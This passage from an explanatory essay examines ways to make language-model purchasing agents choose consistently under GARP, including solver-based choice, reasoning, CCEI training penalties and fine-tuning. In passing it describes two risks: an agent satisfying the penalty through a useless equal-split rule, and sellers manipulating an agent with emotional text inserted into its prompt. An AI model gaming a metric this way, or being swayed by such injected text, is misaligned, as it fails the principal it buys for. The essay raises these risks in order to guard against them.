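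The objection is strongest against the idea that a language model should have one utility function for everything it does. It is much weaker against a test with one principal and one brief, where the question is what the office should buy, not what the model would like. GARP also requires less than expected utility, because it doesn't restrict how probabilities are weighed. Even so, some tasks, such as filling a fixed order at the lowest cost, need a different standard.

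Having a preference ordering is also only part of what people mean by rationality. Reusens and colleagues cite a survey that lists four requirements: grounding in information, logical consistency, indifference to irrelevant context, and preferences that can be ordered. GARP directly tests only the last, so an agent could pass while believing false things about the products.

### Letting a solver choose

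The most direct way to prevent violations is to have a solver make the final choice instead of the language model. The model helps the principal state a utility function, the principal approves it, and the solver finds the best affordable basket for each order. If the goods are divisible, the function stays fixed, and the solver finds the exact optimum, the orders will satisfy GARP. If the goods are sold only in whole packs, the function should include the value of unspent money. By contrast, Chadwick and colleagues' correction adjusts a model's outputs after the model has produced them.

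For example, the office might agree on the function √c + 2√t for c kilos of coffee and t kilos of tea. With $50, coffee at $10 and tea at $20, the solver picks 1.67 kg of each. When the prices swap, it picks 0.28 kg of coffee and 4.44 kg of tea. If the office would never accept so little coffee, the function is wrong, and the principal can see this before the agent places an order.

With this remedy, the difficulty becomes choosing the function. If the language model writes a new function for each order, the contradictions can return. The principal should therefore approve any change to the function, and the tester should treat orders from before and after the change as separate records. Andrews cites related 2026 work by Yamin and colleagues, who estimate utility functions from language models' choices and study how to steer the models towards objectives that users specify.

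### More reasoning before the choice

Letting a model reason before it answers may also reduce violations. Tak and colleagues tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choices among gambles. Across several families and sizes, models that reasoned satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Completeness and transitivity together require preferences to form an ordering. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble leaves the preference between them unchanged.

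The experiment didn't include budgets, so it doesn't show how much reasoning would raise a CCEI. Some problems also remained even with reasoning. Qwen3 4B, which the researchers studied most closely, set a lower price for selling an item than for buying it. An agent that pays $12 for an item and sells it back for $10 loses $2 each time a trader repeats this. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote fair prices instead of defending their own interests. The same model also accepted less compensation for longer delays, although the larger Qwen3 8B showed the normal pattern.

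Reasoning can change an agent's preferences as well as their consistency. Without other instructions, the reasoning models tended to maximise expected gains. If claims on two equally likely events are priced at $1 and $2, an agent that does this spends its whole budget on the cheaper claim and risks ending up with nothing. Its choices can satisfy GARP and expected utility, but a principal saving for retirement would probably reject them.

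Reasoning also does not protect an agent from manipulation through its prompt. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning can make models more sensitive to emotional prompts. A model told to act afraid reasoned about what a frightened person would do and then avoided the gamble. A seller who can insert text into the agent's context might exploit this. The tester should test the agent with the reasoning setting it will use at work, and repeat some of the budgets with emotional language in the product descriptions.

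### Penalising violations in training

Andrews proposes training models to choose consistently. A developer would generate sets of budgets, have the model choose from them, calculate the CCEI and add a penalty of 1 − CCEI to the training objective. Different batches would use different contexts, such as groceries or a retirement portfolio. A second model could search for budgets on which the first is likely to make inconsistent choices. Andrews reports no training run, so it is unknown whether the penalty works in practice.

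Some evidence from forecasting suggests that training can make models more consistent. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models with a penalty for inconsistent beliefs and reduced one type of violation. Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding accurate forecasts made them more coherent, even though the training didn't target coherence. But these studies concern probabilities, which can be checked against outcomes, whereas a choice between coffee and tea has no correct answer unless the principal supplies one.

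A fixed-share rule would bring the penalty to zero without making the agent any more useful. A model that learns to divide every budget equally will satisfy GARP in every context and under every wording, so the second model will never find a violation. In the workshop, that agent still buys 15 usable pairs of nuts and bolts when it could have bought 20. Andrews says the penalty should supplement other training signals, not replace them. The workshop's agent needs a reward for usable pairs, and the developer must ensure that the consistency penalty doesn't outweigh it.

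The CCEI also reflects little of a model's partial progress, because it depends only on the cycle that is hardest to break. Suppose one cycle limits the score to 0.75 and ten unrelated cycles would each limit it to 0.95. Removing those ten leaves the penalty (1 minus the CCEI) at 0.25. A developer could reduce this problem by calculating the penalty on many small batches, though each batch must still be large enough to detect violations.

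*GARP-EFM* adds three objections. The penalty may affect the training algorithm in unexpected ways, and the developer has to choose how much weight to give it. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Nitsch and colleagues, which found that the CCEI and similar indices are highly sensitive to how the measurement is designed. A model could therefore improve on the developer's budgets without becoming more consistent on others. The developer should therefore test the model on budgets, goods and wordings kept out of training.

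### Training on consistent examples

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev put the economic theory into the training data instead. They fine-tuned Amazon's Chronos-2, a time-series forecasting model, on simulated shoppers whose choices satisfy GARP. They generated 50,000 shoppers, each with 50 budgets and three goods, and used 40,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. The fine-tuning changed only added parameters, about 1–2% of the total.

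The model then predicted the choices of 154 people in a portfolio experiment, most of whom violated GARP. Its inputs were each person's first 35 choices and the prices of the later budgets. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles.

| Choices predicted | Error before fine-tuning | Error after fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
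| Next 5 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| Next 10 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| Next 15 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

Over the next ten choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. The fine-tuned model tended to be more accurate for people whose choices were more consistent, but the correlation between its accuracy and their CCEI was only 0.46.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from GARP. The simulated shoppers also spent exactly their budgets and faced changing prices, so the model may have gained much of its accuracy by learning how prices and budgets limit quantities. To separate the two effects, the researchers could fine-tune another copy on shoppers who spend the same budgets at random.

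These results are about predicting human choices, not about whether an agent's own choices are consistent. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest checking whether the model's predictions satisfy GARP, but they don't report doing so. Accurate predictions of an inconsistent person's choices should reproduce the inconsistencies anyway.

A developer could try the same kind of training on a purchasing agent. But because each simulated shopper has its own preferences, the agent might learn to continue a consistent purchase history without learning which preference ordering to follow when it has no history. An agent that starts a new session for every purchase would still need the principal's preferences in its brief.
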